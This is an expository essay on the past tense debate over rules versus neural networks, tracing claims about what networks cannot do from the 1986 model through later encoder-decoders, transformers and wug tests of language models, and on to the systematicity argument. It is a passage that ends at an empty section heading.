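# What the past tense debate teaches about confident claims that neural networks cannot do something

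## The past tense debate and what it means to say a network cannot do something

The past tense debate is a dispute in cognitive science over how people know that the past of *walk* is *walked* and the past of *sing* is *sang*. One side holds that a speaker's mind contains rules, one of which produces *-ed*. The other side holds that the mind contains a great many simple connections, with strengths adjusted by experience, and that "add *-ed*" is only an observer's summary of what those connections do. Verb endings are a small topic, but Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) recall that researchers came to see the dispute as a way to study some of the most important issues in their field. The dispute also produced a detailed argument about what a neural network could not do, and its proponents soon had to explain publicly how broadly they meant it to apply.

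Generative linguistics and neural network research began in the same year but had almost no contact for three decades. Pater (2018), in *Generative linguistics and neural networks at 60*, dates both to 1957. That year the linguist Noam Chomsky published *Syntactic Structures*, which treats a grammar as a device that generates sentences, and the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt published a short report on the perceptron, an early neural network. Research on networks faded in the later 1960s and revived in the 1980s. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a network that learned past tenses without any rules. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince answered with *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), the most influential of three long critiques in one issue of the journal *Cognition*. Network research grew again in the 2010s, and linguists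 and computer scientists returned to the old questions.

### Why verbs became the test

English has about 180 irregular verbs, by Pinker and Prince's count, and the rest follow a regular pattern. Some irregulars are arbitrary (*go*, *went*), while others come in families that sound alike, such as *sing*, *ring* and *spring*. Someone who says *went* must have memorized it, but someone who says *walked* may have either memorized it or built it on the spot, and we can't tell which from the word alone.

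In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Jean Berko avoided the difficulty by inventing words. She showed children a picture of a man swinging an object, told them he knew how to *rick* and had done the same thing yesterday, and asked them to finish the sentence "Yesterday he ...". No child had ever heard *ricked*, so a child who said it could not be repeating a memorized word. Psychologists call this a wug test, after the wug, a birdlike creature on one of her cards.

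Among the preschoolers, aged four and five, 73 percent produced *ricked*, 63 percent *glinged* and 60 percent *binged*. But only 36 percent managed *spowed* and 32 percent *motted*, even though 72 percent could say *melted*. Berko also tested twelve adults, all college graduates. Three quarters of them turned *gling* into *glang* or *glung*, by analogy with verbs like *sing* and *cling*, while only one child out of 86 said *glang*.

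A child who has been saying *came* correctly will start to say *comed*. This is an overregularization, in which the child applies the regular pattern to an irregular verb. Many theorists took such errors, together with Berko's results such as *ricked*, as strong evidence that children learn a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland chose the past tense because, if a network without rules could reproduce these facts, the best-known evidence for rules would be much weaker.

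### A rule and a network on the same verbs

A symbolic rule is an explicit instruction that applies to a whole category. Pinker and Prince write the rule for regular verbs as Past(x) = x + 'ed'. The x is a variable that any verb can fill, including a newly coined one such as *spow*, which becomes *spowed*. The verb's sound matters only afterwards, when separate pronunciation rules determine whether the ending sounds as it does in *walked*, *jogged* or *sweated*. Irregular verbs have their own entries, such as Past(go) = went, and a specific entry blocks the general rule, which is why adults do not say *goed*.

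A connectionist model contains no such line. McClelland (1988) uses the term for models that compute through connections among simple processing units. A toy model with three units shows how one works. One input unit turns on when a verb ends in *-k*, another when a verb ends in *-ing*, and a single output unit stands for "add *-ed*". Each connection from an input unit to the output unit has a weight, a number that may be positive or negative. The output unit adds up the weights from the input units that are on, and turns on if the total exceeds a threshold. The weights and the threshold start at zero.

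Training by error correction starts with *walk*. The *-k* unit is on and the total is 0, which does not exceed the threshold of 0, so the output unit stays off. This is a mistake, because *walk* takes *-ed*. The correction raises the weight from the active input unit by one step and lowers the threshold by one step, so the *-k* weight becomes 1 and the threshold −1. The next verb is *sing*. The total is 0, which exceeds −1, so the output unit turns on, which is wrong because *sing* does not take *-ed*. The correction lowers the *-ing* weight to −1 and raises the threshold back to 0. On a second pass the network gets both verbs right, so nothing changes. Rosenblatt devised this procedure, and Rumelhart and McClelland used it on a far larger network in which chance partly determined whether a unit turned on.

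Two right answers out of two mean little, since the network may have only fit the verbs in its training set. Held-out testing addresses this by applying Berko's method to machines, keeping some items out of training and scoring the network on those alone. For *rick*, the toy's total is 1, so it adds *-ed*. For *gling*, the total is −1, so it does not add *-ed*, which matches Berko's adults rather than her children. For *spow*, neither input unit turns on, so the total is 0 and the output unit stays off. The toy therefore fails on a verb that the rule handles without difficulty.

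Pinker and Prince found this kind of problem in the real network. They argued that the regular rule attaches its ending to "word", a variable that stands for any permissible string of sounds, whereas the network had tied the ending to the particular strings it was trained on.

But the result changes if the toy's training set includes one more verb, *play*, with an input unit for the ending *-ay*. The network gets *play* wrong at first, and the correction sets the new weight to 1 and the threshold to −1. All three training verbs now come out right, and so does *spow*, because its total of 0 exceeds the new threshold. One extra regular verb has turned *-ed* into something like a default. This doesn't answer Pinker and Prince, since the toy only decides whether to add *-ed* and never has to produce the sounds of *spow* itself. But it does show that a small difference may determine whether a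 network fails or succeeds, even when the design is the same.

Other failures resist any amount of retraining. Imagine a dialect that puts *-ed* on verbs that begin with *s-* and on verbs that end in *-ing*, but not on verbs that do both, so that *spow* and *gling* take the ending while *sing* and *rick* do not. With one input unit for each property, no choice of weights will work. Each property alone has to carry the total over the threshold, and then the two together carry it further over. (The threshold cannot be below zero, or *rick* would take *-ed* as well.)

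A hidden layer, a set of units between input and output whose activity the network learns for itself, removes the obstacle. One hidden unit can turn on for verbs with at least one of the properties, and another only for verbs with both. If the first has a weight of 2 to the output unit, the second a weight of −2, and the output unit a threshold of 1, then the output unit receives a total of 2 for *spow* and *gling*, which take *-ed*, and 0 for *sing* and *rick*, which do not.

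Adding a hidden layer makes a network harder to train, as Pater explains. Without a hidden layer, Rosenblatt's procedure will always find suitable weights if any exist. When there is a hidden layer, the training examples specify only the final output, not what each hidden unit should have done. Back-propagation, the method behind the revival of the 1980s, sends the error backwards from the output through the hidden layer and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. It works surprisingly well but isn't guaranteed to find the best weights.

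### What "cannot" can mean

Someone who says a network cannot form the past tense of new verbs may mean any of four things, and different evidence would refute each.

| Kind of claim | The same sentence, recast | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| About one model | This network fails on new verbs. | The same trained network gets those verbs right in a fair rerun. |
| About a class | Every network of this design fails on new verbs. | One network that meets the stated conditions succeeds. If the claim rests on a proof, the proof must contain an error. |
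| About all networks | No neural network can succeed on new verbs. | One network of any design succeeds. |
| About explanation | A network's success on new verbs would not explain how children do it. | Children learn, err and lose the ability in the ways the network does, where rules predict otherwise. |

The toy model trained on *walk* and *sing* still fails on *spow*, however other networks perform, so the claim about that one model stands. The version also trained on *play* succeeds, which refutes the claim that every network of this design fails on *spow*. If the one that succeeded had instead been a network with a hidden layer, it would have refuted only the claim about all networks, because it has a different design.

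Claims about a class vary widely in strength. The claim about the imaginary dialect has a proof. More often, a claim rests on a few failures and a diagnosis of what they have in common, and then it can be hard to tell even what belongs to the class.

Pinker and Prince faced this question within months, when the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad challenged them to say whether they thought networks were unable to learn the past tense. The exchange appeared in an electronic newsletter, AIList Digest, as *Harnad .vs. Pinker & Prince on language acquisition/connectionism* (1988). They denied claiming that no network could learn it, saying "there may be some nets that can learn it". They stood by their finding that Rumelhart and McClelland's model failed. They also predicted the same failures in any network that handled the regular past by associating sound features of the stem with sound features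 of the past form, and they pointed to a second model, by Egedi and Sproat, that used a hidden layer and back-propagation and had failed in nearly the same way.

Harnad replied that he had reread the paper and still found it ambiguous. He granted that two networks had failed but questioned whether two tries were enough, and he thought it an open question whether networks with hidden layers had comparable limits. Two failures are weak evidence for a claim about a whole class of networks, though the evidence is stronger because the two networks differed in so many other ways. Harnad also had a point about the wording. In their introduction, Pinker and Prince call many of the shortcomings "irremediable", or remediable only by copying the symbolic theory. In their closing pages, they deny that the problems show interesting network models of language to be impossible in principle. A reader who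 remembers only the introduction will think they made a claim about all networks, which they insisted they had not.

Pinker and Prince cared most about explanation. They wrote to Harnad that the question was how children in fact learn the rule. Two years earlier, Rumelhart and McClelland had made much the same distinction between what networks can compute and how people learn language. They expected some critics to object that networks lacked the computing power for language, which they thought was simply mistaken. They expected others to object that the details of how people acquire and use language pointed to explicit rules, and they wrote their chapter to answer this second objection.

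A score on the task alone cannot settle that question. Most of Berko's preschoolers failed on *motted*, so a network that got it and every other new verb right would outperform them but resemble them less. The relevant evidence is how the ability develops, what influences it and how it breaks down. In 2002 McClelland and Patterson compared what the two accounts predict. If children acquire a rule, they should acquire it suddenly and apply it uniformly, whatever a verb sounds like or means, and brain damage should be able to impair the rule separately from memory for irregular verbs. The connectionist account predicts the opposite on each point.

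However, a network might match children very closely because its designer had built a rule into it. Pinker and Prince granted that a network wired to behave exactly like a rule-learning algorithm could learn the past tense, but said that the rule would then be the explanation. Their test was to ask why the network was wired as it was. If the answer had to come from the theory of rules ("because the regular ending is a default that ignores sound"), the network merely implemented the rule.

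A critic could abuse this test by calling every successful network an implementation, and then nothing could count against the claim about explanation. But Pinker and Prince described two kinds of evidence that would call for a revised understanding of language. A network with hidden layers might depart from the rules in the same systematic ways that people do, or its hidden units might correspond to nothing recognizable in a grammar, though in 1988 they saw no reason to expect such a network.

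## How later networks did on the past tense

Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 network had one layer of trainable connections, and many of its successors in the 1990s added a hidden layer. The extra layer didn't solve another problem, which was that verbs vary in length while a simple network has a fixed number of input and output units. Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman, who published multilayer models in 1991 and 1993, avoided this problem by inventing a language in which every word had three syllables and the past tense followed a few patterns. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, reviewed the models of that decade and found that many others had simplified the task too. Some only chose from a short list of endings. Others started from a verb's meaning instead of its sound, so they could reproduce the verbs they had learned but could not inflect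 a new one.

Plunkett and Marchman also revised what a model had to explain. Psychologists had described a U-shaped curve, in which a child says *came*, then *comed* for a while, then *came* again. Plunkett and Marchman observed that irregular verbs do not all follow this curve at the same time. A single verb may switch several times between the correct form and the overregularized one, and different verbs do so at different rates.

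By 2002 the two sides were arguing mostly about evidence from people. That year Pinker and McClelland, each with a co-author, restated their positions in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Each side claimed support from how people learn, use and lose the regular ending.

To judge whether children learn the regular ending suddenly, both sides used the same recordings of three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah. Gary Marcus and colleagues had argued in 1992 that a child's first overregularization marks the moment when the child acquires the rule. Around that moment, Adam went from using the ending in 0 percent of the cases that required it to 100 percent within three months. But McClelland and Patterson pointed out that the 100 percent was based on eight observations. Over a slightly longer window in the same recordings, his use rose from 24 to 44 percent in six months. All three children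 took about a year to go from using the ending very little to using it fairly reliably.

Adults don't apply the *-ed* ending uniformly either. English has more than 300 verbs that end in a sound like the last one in *rush* or *laugh*, and all of them are regular. Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes found that people rate *-ed* more highly on invented verbs with such endings. Meaning also affects which form people choose. When Michael Ramscar put the invented verb *frink* in a story where it seemed to mean something like drinking, people typically said *frank*. More people said *frinked* when the story made it seem to mean something like blinking.

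The evidence from brain damage had looked better for Pinker. One patient produced 69 percent of irregular past tenses correctly but only 20 percent of regular ones. However, regular past tenses tend to end in longer consonant clusters, which are harder to pronounce. Patterson, McClelland and others found ten patients with the same pattern and retested them on regular and irregular verbs matched for difficulty of pronunciation. The gap disappeared, and the patients got 26 percent of irregulars and 29 percent of regulars correct.

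These findings are evidence against a rule that appears suddenly and depends on nothing about a verb except that it is a verb. They don't show that any particular network works as people do. McClelland and Patterson admitted that existing models had limitations, and that a model with many graded rules might fit the same facts as well as a network could.

### A network that writes whole words

Kirov and Cotterell returned to the original task with an encoder-decoder, a two-network design that engineers had developed for machine translation. The encoder reads a verb one sound at a time and stores a record of each sound that also reflects the sounds around it. The decoder produces the past tense one sound at a time. At each step, it weights some of the encoder's records more than others, combines them with the sounds it has already produced, and assigns a probability to every possible next sound.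 For *sag*, it should produce the three sounds of the stem, then *d*, then a symbol that ends the word. Because the decoder produces this symbol itself, words can have any length.

The encoder-decoder also avoids a problem with the 1986 network, which coded each word as an unordered set of three-sound pieces. Under that code, *slit* and *silt* shared no pieces, while *algal* ("straight") and *algalgal* ("ramrod straight"), two words in the Australian language Oykangand, had identical codes. The encoder-decoder receives the sounds in order. It starts with no information about them, not even which are vowels, and has to learn whatever it needs.

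Kirov and Cotterell used 4,039 English verbs, 168 of them irregular. They trained the network on a random 80 percent and split the rest into two sets, one for checking progress and one for the final test. Each verb counted once, however common it is in speech. After 100 passes through the training verbs, the network got 99.8 percent of them right, including 97.6 percent of the irregulars. On the final test, it got 98.9 percent of the regular verbs right and 28.6 percent of the irregular ones.

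We should expect people to score low on unseen irregulars too. Nothing in the sound of *go* suggests *went*, and an adult who had never met the past tense of *throw* would probably say *throwed*. All the network's errors on held-out irregulars were overregularizations of this kind. Similar training verbs helped it with the five it got right on the final test. *Retold*, *partook* and *withdrew* contain familiar verbs, *slung* follows *flung* and *clung*, and *forsook* resembles *took*. The exact percentage means little, because the test set had only about 17 irregulars, a tenth of the 168, so a single verb moves the score by several points. The same network scored 53.3 percent on the other held-out set.

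The errors also looked more human than the 1986 network's. That network had produced blends such as *ated*, which children rarely say, and the new one produced none. Its few mistakes on held-out regular verbs each changed a single vowel, as in *thun* for *thin* and *drooled* for *drawl*. For comparison, Kirov and Cotterell trained a rule-learning program by Albright and Hayes on the same verbs. It got every held-out regular verb right but never ranked an irregular form first, even for irregular verbs in its training set.

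Critics in 1988 had also complained that a network for the past tense could not share what it learned with other endings, even though *walked* ends in a *t* sound and *jogged* in a *d* sound for the same reason that *walks* ends in an *s* sound and *jogs* in a *z* sound. Kirov and Cotterell trained one network on four verb forms at once, labeling each verb with the form they wanted. The final accuracy hardly changed, but the network reached it in fewer passes through the training data.

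They concluded that most of the 1988 criticisms do not apply to neural networks in general, though they said Pinker and Prince "imply" that they do. Pinker and Prince had told Harnad that they did not mean their criticisms to apply that widely. The result is more relevant to their narrower prediction, that networks linking stem sounds to past-tense sounds would keep failing in the same ways. The encoder-decoder converts stem sounds to past-tense sounds without a list of words or a stated rule, and most of the failures did not recur. A defender of the prediction could reply that it was never meant to cover a network that keeps sounds in order and can use each one as it produces the output, but Pinker and Prince's wording doesn't settle whether it was.

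### Comparing the answers with people's

Accuracy on real verbs cannot show whether a network treats new verbs as people do. Kirov and Cotterell therefore compared their network's answers with those from an experiment in which Albright and Hayes had asked people for the past tenses of 58 invented verbs. A person given *scride* might answer *scrided*, *scrode* or *scrid*, and the share of people who choose each answer is a more detailed target than a single correct form. Kirov and Cotterell used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the network and the people put the verbs in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The network scored 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, somewhat above the rule-learning program's 0.35 and 0.36.

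That advantage came from one trained network. A network's weights start at random values, so each training run gives a slightly different result. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained the same design 20 times. Accuracy on the training verbs was near its maximum every time, which confirmed the main result. But the correlation with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell had happened to report a run near the top of the range.

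The instability arises partly because the networks give nearly all the probability to one answer. Given *nold*, one of them assigned 98.7 percent probability to *nolded* and 1.2 percent to *nelt*. When the regular forms of most verbs have probabilities near 99 percent, tiny differences determine how the verbs rank, and a new random start can change the ranking even if the network still adds *-ed* to nearly all of them. Corkery and colleagues therefore tried a second measure, which compared possible answers for the same verb, but it also varied a good deal.

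They then tried a comparison more favorable to the networks. The human figures came from a group, so perhaps each trained network should stand for one person. They trained 50 networks, drew 100 answers per verb from each, and pooled them. The correlation for regular forms rose to 0.45, but for irregular forms it was only 0.19. An irregular form was the networks' most common answer for four of the verbs, but people's for only one, *chind*, which people left unchanged and the networks turned into *chound*.

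The correlations were better after ten passes of training, at 0.47 and 0.50, than after a hundred. But after ten passes the networks got only 6.5 percent of real irregular verbs right, a combination of results that no adult speaker shows.

The older program by Albright and Hayes fitted people best in six of eight comparisons, which used different kinds of human data and two kinds of correlation. This result favored rules, though not the rule that Pinker and Prince had proposed. The program learns many rules of different scope. One adds the ending heard in *wanted* after *t* or *d*, while another covers *read*, *lead* and *breed*. Each rule has a confidence score that depends on how many verbs it could apply to and how often it is right. The model that fitted people best was therefore a graded one, of the kind that McClelland and Patterson had said might be hard to tell apart from a network.

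Transformers, the design behind today's language models, gave results similar to those of earlier networks when researchers trained them on verbs alone. In *How do we get there?*, Ma and Gao (2022) trained various small transformers under different conditions. In their main tests, the networks got at least 93 percent of unseen regular verbs right and between 0 and 22 percent of unseen irregulars. For regular forms, the correlation between the networks' answers and people's ranged from −0.19 to 0.70, depending on the set-up. People were also more flexible. For all but one of the invented verbs, at least one person offered an irregular form, while the two networks that matched people best gave only the regular form for 27 and 36 of the verbs.

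Ma and Gao found signs that the networks sort verbs into regular and irregular. In one version, the network had to output the label "regular" or "irregular" before the past tense. When the researchers forced the correct label, accuracy on unseen irregulars rose from 12 percent at best to between 14 and 57 percent. So the network could often have produced a suitable vowel change but didn't because it had misclassified the verb.

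### Learning on a child's schedule

Even if a network matched adults, it might not learn the past tense as children do. Payne and Kodner (2025), in *Some Innate Characteristics of Neural Models of Morphological Inflection*, compared modern networks with children on three points and found the old problems unsolved on all three.

As networks became more accurate, they also learned from more data than a child needs. By one estimate, a child works out these patterns from a vocabulary of 500 to 1,000 words of all kinds. The 1986 network learned from 420 verbs, which is fairly realistic. Kirov and Cotterell's network learned from about 3,500 verbs, and one version learned from several forms of each. Later projects used tens of thousands of nouns, or 100 million words of running text.

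Newer networks also make different errors from children. Children readily say *goed* but almost never turn *wipe* into *wope*. Payne and Kodner collected several studies in which newer networks make the second kind of error too often. These include the results of Corkery and colleagues and work from 2023 that found the problem in English and Arabic with two other designs. The 1986 network famously produced *membled* as the past tense of *mail*, and a 2019 study found errors as strange as that in 11 of the 12 languages it examined.

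The last is the temporary drop in accuracy on irregular verbs when a child starts to use *-ed* productively. Rumelhart and McClelland's network showed this drop, but only because they trained it first on a small set of mostly irregular verbs and then added many regular ones. Kirov and Cotterell kept their training list fixed and saw no general drop, although individual verbs did swing in the way Plunkett and Marchman had described. The network's answer for *cling* changed from *clinged* to *clung*, to *cling*, and back to *clinged* before settling on *clung*. However, those swings occurred over repeated passes through the same thousands of verbs, whereas a child's vocabulary grows. In a 2021 study, Belth and colleagues gave the same kind of network gradually larger vocabularies and found no drop at all.

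Payne and Kodner conclude that these shortcomings are "innate" to networks as a class of learner. Their evidence is stronger than the two failures Harnad questioned in 1988, since it covers several designs and more than one language. But most of these networks were also trained in the same way, by correcting errors on lists of word pairs, without sentences or any information about what the verbs meant. McClelland and Patterson had already argued that an adequate model would need meanings. The training may have caused the failures, and the studies so far can't distinguish this explanation from Payne and Kodner's.

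### German plurals and the most frequent pattern

English has a weakness as a test case because its regular pattern is also by far its most frequent, covering 86 percent of the thousand most common verbs. A network that simply extends the most frequent pattern will look as if it had learned a default. German nouns seemed to offer a way to distinguish the two, because *-s* is only one of several plural endings and occurs on a small fraction of nouns. Marcus and colleagues argued in *German Inflection: The Exception That Proves the Rule* (1995) that speakers still fall back on *-s* when they find nothing better in memory, as with names and foreign words. If so, speakers have a default that they cannot have acquired by extending the most frequent pattern.

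Marcus used arguments of this kind to make a prediction about all networks, which Payne (2025) states in *Are Neural Networks Good Linguistic Models?* as the claim that every connectionist model will always match the distribution of its input. She calls this a bold claim for 1995, made with little evidence, and adds that nobody has disproved it in 30 years.

Several later results support her. McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez (2020), in *Inflecting when there's no majority*, tested encoder-decoders on German plurals. By Ma and Gao's account, the networks extended the most frequent ending to invented nouns too readily and did not match German speakers. A study from 2021 found transformers similarly dependent on frequency in both English and German. Ma and Gao's own experiments point the same way. When they cut the number of regular verbs per training pass until irregular verbs outnumbered them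 by more than two to one, accuracy on unseen regular verbs fell from above 90 percent to between 52 and 61 percent. (Those networks also saw far fewer verbs on each pass, which must account for some of the fall.)

The most detailed evidence comes from Spanish. The verb *poner*, "to put", has the stem *pon-* in most of its present tense, but *pong-* in *pongo*, "I put", and throughout the subjunctive, which expresses wishes and doubts, among other things. About 7 percent of Spanish verbs follow this pattern, for no reason of sound or meaning that linguists can identify. Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026), in *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, trained five kinds of transformer on different mixtures of verbs. The networks did badly on whichever kind of verb was rare in training, even when that was the regular kind.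 When verbs like *poner* made up 90 percent of the training verbs, accuracy on new regular verbs dropped to between 24 and 29 percent.

The oldest of three replies to Marcus concerns the German facts. McClelland and Patterson cited experiments by Ulrike Hahn and Ramin Nakisa in which speakers did not use *-s* uniformly across the situations that supposedly call for it. Only surnames took it almost always. Two members of the Mann family are *Manns*, but two girls named Ulrike can be *Ulriken*. If speakers have no general *-s* default, failing to learn one is not a flaw in a network. This reply weakens the original argument, but it does not help the networks of 2020, whose output differed from what German speakers did.

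It also matters which distribution a network is supposed to match. In one of Ma and Gao's conditions, each regular verb appeared once, while irregular verbs appeared as often as they do in a large collection of text, so 92 percent of the training examples were irregular. The networks still got at least 93 percent of new regular verbs right. They followed how many different verbs take *-ed*, not how often each pattern appeared. Many psychologists think people do the same, so if "matching the input" includes this, the phrase describes human learners too.

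Another reply is that how much a network depends on frequency varies with its design. The Spanish networks received grammatical labels such as "first person singular" as well as the verb's letters. Two of the designs placed each label in the sequence as if it were another letter, while the other three gave the labels no order. When verbs like *poner* made up only 10 percent of the training data, the first two designs got 10 and 37 percent of such verbs right, and the other three got 55 to 58 percent. The researchers infer that the heavy reliance on frequency in earlier work came from one standard architecture, not from neural inflection models in general.

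But even the better designs did not extend the pattern as people do. In an earlier experiment, 107 Spanish speakers completed invented verbs with two alternating stems. They produced the expected stem more often in the "I" form (37 percent) than in the subjunctive (27 to 29 percent). The three better designs produced it 79 to 88 percent of the time in the subjunctive and almost never in the "I" form. The invented verbs alternated between consonants in ways no Spanish verb does, so some of the difference may be due to unfamiliar sounds.

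A weaker version of Marcus's claim has held up. Researchers have found in several languages that networks that learn inflection from word lists favour whichever pattern covers the most words, often more than people do. No one has proved the universal version, and it is hard to test as long as any effect of frequency counts as evidence for it. A clear counterexample would be a network that extends a rare ending to new words in exactly the cases where speakers do. None of the networks described here has done that, though few of the experiments could have shown it.

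### Wug tests of language models

The networks described so far learned only inflection. Large language models pick it up while learning to predict text. In a 2023 test on invented words in English, German, Tamil and Turkish, ChatGPT-3.5 fell short of the best human annotator. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) tested six models and 160 people on the plurals of 30 invented nouns in each of four languages. BERT, an older model that fills gaps in text, failed almost completely. The other five models, which included GPT-4 and Grok 3, did not differ significantly from people overall. In Spanish, four of the five got every plural right, compared with 95.7 percent for people.

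In English the five models did significantly better than people, who scored 84.8 percent. This is partly because the researchers counted only the regular plural as correct, so the people and models that turned *sungus* into *sungi* lost a point. By the same standard, Berko's adults would have lost points for *glang*, although such answers are good evidence of how adults use analogy.

The models were weakest in Catalan, which has the fewest speakers of the four languages. The number of speakers, a rough stand-in for the amount of training text, predicted the models' accuracy better than a measure of grammatical complexity did. Pantelidou and colleagues therefore think the resemblance to human ability is superficial. Their test was also fairly easy. Each invented noun was a real noun with a consonant changed, like *bocket* and *rospital*, so a model could get it right by treating it like the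 word it resembles.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, ruled out that shortcut by inventing words with no spelling. They studied the choice between *a* and *an*, which depends on the next word's first sound, not its first letter, so it is *an hour* but *a university*. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers. Kim and Lee looked for a combination of these numbers that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from those beginning with a consonant sound. They fitted it only on words whose spelling and sound agree, such as *apple* and *banana*, then tested it on exceptions, where the two disagree. In three small models, it correctly classified 41 of 41, 39 of 41 and 49 of 50 exceptions.

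Kim and Lee then tested whether the models use this quantity. They generated 500 artificial words per model by drawing random lists of numbers that statistically resemble those of real words, and varied only that one combination in each word. As its value moved from the level typical of consonants to the level typical of vowels, the models switched from preferring *a* to preferring *an*. The models could not have memorized an article for these words, because the words were new to them.

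This comes close to what people usually mean by following a rule, since one property of a new item determines the outcome whatever else is true of it. Kim and Lee say they mean rule-like behaviour, and that their experiments cannot show whether the model contains a symbolic rule. Pinker and Prince's test was to ask why a network is wired as it is. Here the wiring came from training on text, not from a designer building in the grammar of *a* and *an*. But the models learned from far more text than any child hears, so Payne and Kodner's objection about realistic input applies even more strongly to them.

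### The charges of 1988, one by one

Pinker and Prince's criticisms covered the network's accuracy, its way of coding words, and its resemblance to children. The table shows where each main criticism stands.

| Charge against the 1986 network | Later evidence | State |
|---|---|---|
| By their estimate, it preferred the right past tense for only about 67 percent of verbs. | Kirov and Cotterell reached 98.9 percent on unseen regular verbs and 97.6 percent on trained irregulars. | Met |
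| Its code for words could not tell *algal* from *algalgal*, and hid the likeness of *slit* and *silt*. | An encoder-decoder reads sounds in order and reuses what it has learned about each sound. | Met |
| It could not share sound patterns between the past tense and other endings. | One network learned four verb forms together, and learned them faster. | Met |
| It produced blends and strange forms, such as *ated* and *membled*. | Kirov and Cotterell found no blends in English. Payne and Kodner cite strange forms from other recent networks in 11 of 12 languages. | Partly met |
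| It gave regular verbs irregular past tenses, such as *pang* for *ping*. | The error is now rare on real verbs. Corkery and colleagues found too much of it on invented ones. | Partly met |
| It broke down on new verbs unlike those it had learned. | Later networks handle new verbs that sound like ordinary English. Corkery and colleagues left odder ones, such as *out-Gorbachev*, to future tests. | Partly met |
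| Its childlike drop in accuracy came from a change in the training verbs. | With a fixed list, single verbs swing back and forth, but no general drop appears. | Still standing |
| It could not give words that sound alike different past tenses, as in *wrote* and *righted*. | Networks that receive only sounds still cannot. A label identifying the word should solve this. | Still standing |
| It could learn patterns that no human language has, such as reversing every word. | Kirov and Cotterell think newer networks probably can too, and leave open which patterns they find harder. | Still standing |

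The charge about words that sound alike is minor, and Kirov and Cotterell note that the rule learner Pinker and Prince had in mind has the same problem. The missing drop in accuracy matters much more, because Rumelhart and McClelland had offered such a drop as their main evidence that the network learned as children do. On the whole, later networks fix the problems with what the 1986 network could produce, but do much less to resolve the complaints about how children learn.

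In their 2014 review of 25 years of argument, Seidenberg and Plaut wrote that it is not clear who "won", but they thought the network side had changed the field. Researchers who once concentrated on describing a speaker's grammar in the abstract now pay much more attention to the statistics of the language people hear and to how people learn from them. The later encoder-decoder results haven't produced a winner either. Ma and Gao found that their transformers appeared to sort verbs into regular and irregular but fitted human answers poorly, and they suggested that a better model of people might combine the two accounts.

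## The argument that networks cannot explain systematic thought

The issue of *Cognition* that carried Pinker and Prince's critique also included *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made the broader argument that connectionist models could not explain thought in general. Anyone who can think that John saw Mary can also think that Mary saw John, a fact Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity. They said that a symbolic theory explains this fact and a connectionist theory does not.

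### The argument step by step

Both sides of the argument accepted that thinking involves mental representations, which are internal states that stand for things in the world. They disagreed about how these states relate to each other.

The next premise is that thought is systematic. To use Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, no native speaker of English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who learns a language from a phrase book, however, might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn called a mind "punctate" if its abilities are unrelated in this way, and they said that no such minds exist. They were "prepared to bet" that the same holds for animals, so that no animal could learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle without being able to learn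 the reverse.

They chose this premise because connectionists would find it hard to reject. An older argument for symbols started from the claim that people can in principle understand endlessly many sentences, and connectionists could simply deny that claim. It is much harder to deny that people who understand one short sentence also understand its reversal.

Systematicity is easy to explain in a symbolic system. The thought that John saw Mary is a structure with parts, one of which means John. If the system allows any structure of the form "name, verb, name", then it also allows "Mary saw John", which has the same parts and the same form. Reasoning works on form too, so a rule that turns "P and Q" into "P" applies whatever P and Q are.

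Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network has nothing comparable. The only relation between its nodes is that they affect one another's activity. A researcher may label one node "John saw Mary", but the label has no effect on what the network does, and no part of the node means John. So a network could have this node and lack one for "Mary saw John", just as a person can know the word *rabbit* without knowing *tree*. They added that replacing the single node with a pattern over many nodes makes no difference, because those nodes need not mean anything separately.

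Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level where thinking happens. Their conclusion also depends on the premise that a good theory must predict systematicity, not merely permit it.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates that last premise with an imaginary language of exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. We can read *a* as John, *b* as Mary and *R* as "saw". A machine could store the four sentences as a list and never make a mistake. But a list could just as easily contain only three of them, so it can't explain why every speaker has all four. The rule "any name, then R, then any name" does explain it, because two names in two places give 2 × 2 = 4 sentences. If the speakers learn a third name, the rule immediately allows nine sentences, while the list needs five new entries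 and could lack any of them.

Symbolic theories can also fail to be systematic. A theorist could stipulate that only John may fill the first place, which would rule out "Mary saw John". Goodale and Mascarenhas grant this but reply that the stipulation complicates the theory and needs its own justification. Symbols therefore offer systematicity by default, which is a weaker advantage than Fodor and Pylyshyn's wording often suggests.

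### What they allowed networks to do

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, since designers can wire networks to produce almost any mapping from inputs to outputs. They also accepted that a network can implement a symbolic system, with its units and connections carrying out the symbolic operations, and they had "no principled objection" to connectionism as a theory of how brains do this. They pointed out that an ordinary digital computer is also a network of elements that switch when their input crosses a threshold, yet what it computes is best described in terms of symbols.

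Their claim is therefore about explanation, and a test score alone could not refute it. A connectionist would have to explain why punctate minds don't exist without building in a symbolic system, since the symbols would then be the explanation. Pinker and Prince had said the same about a network wired to follow the past tense rule. *Systematicity redux*, a later defence, presents this as a dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is an inadequate theory of the mind, and if it explains systematicity by implementing symbols, it is not an alternative to symbolic theories.

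### Smolensky's roles and fillers

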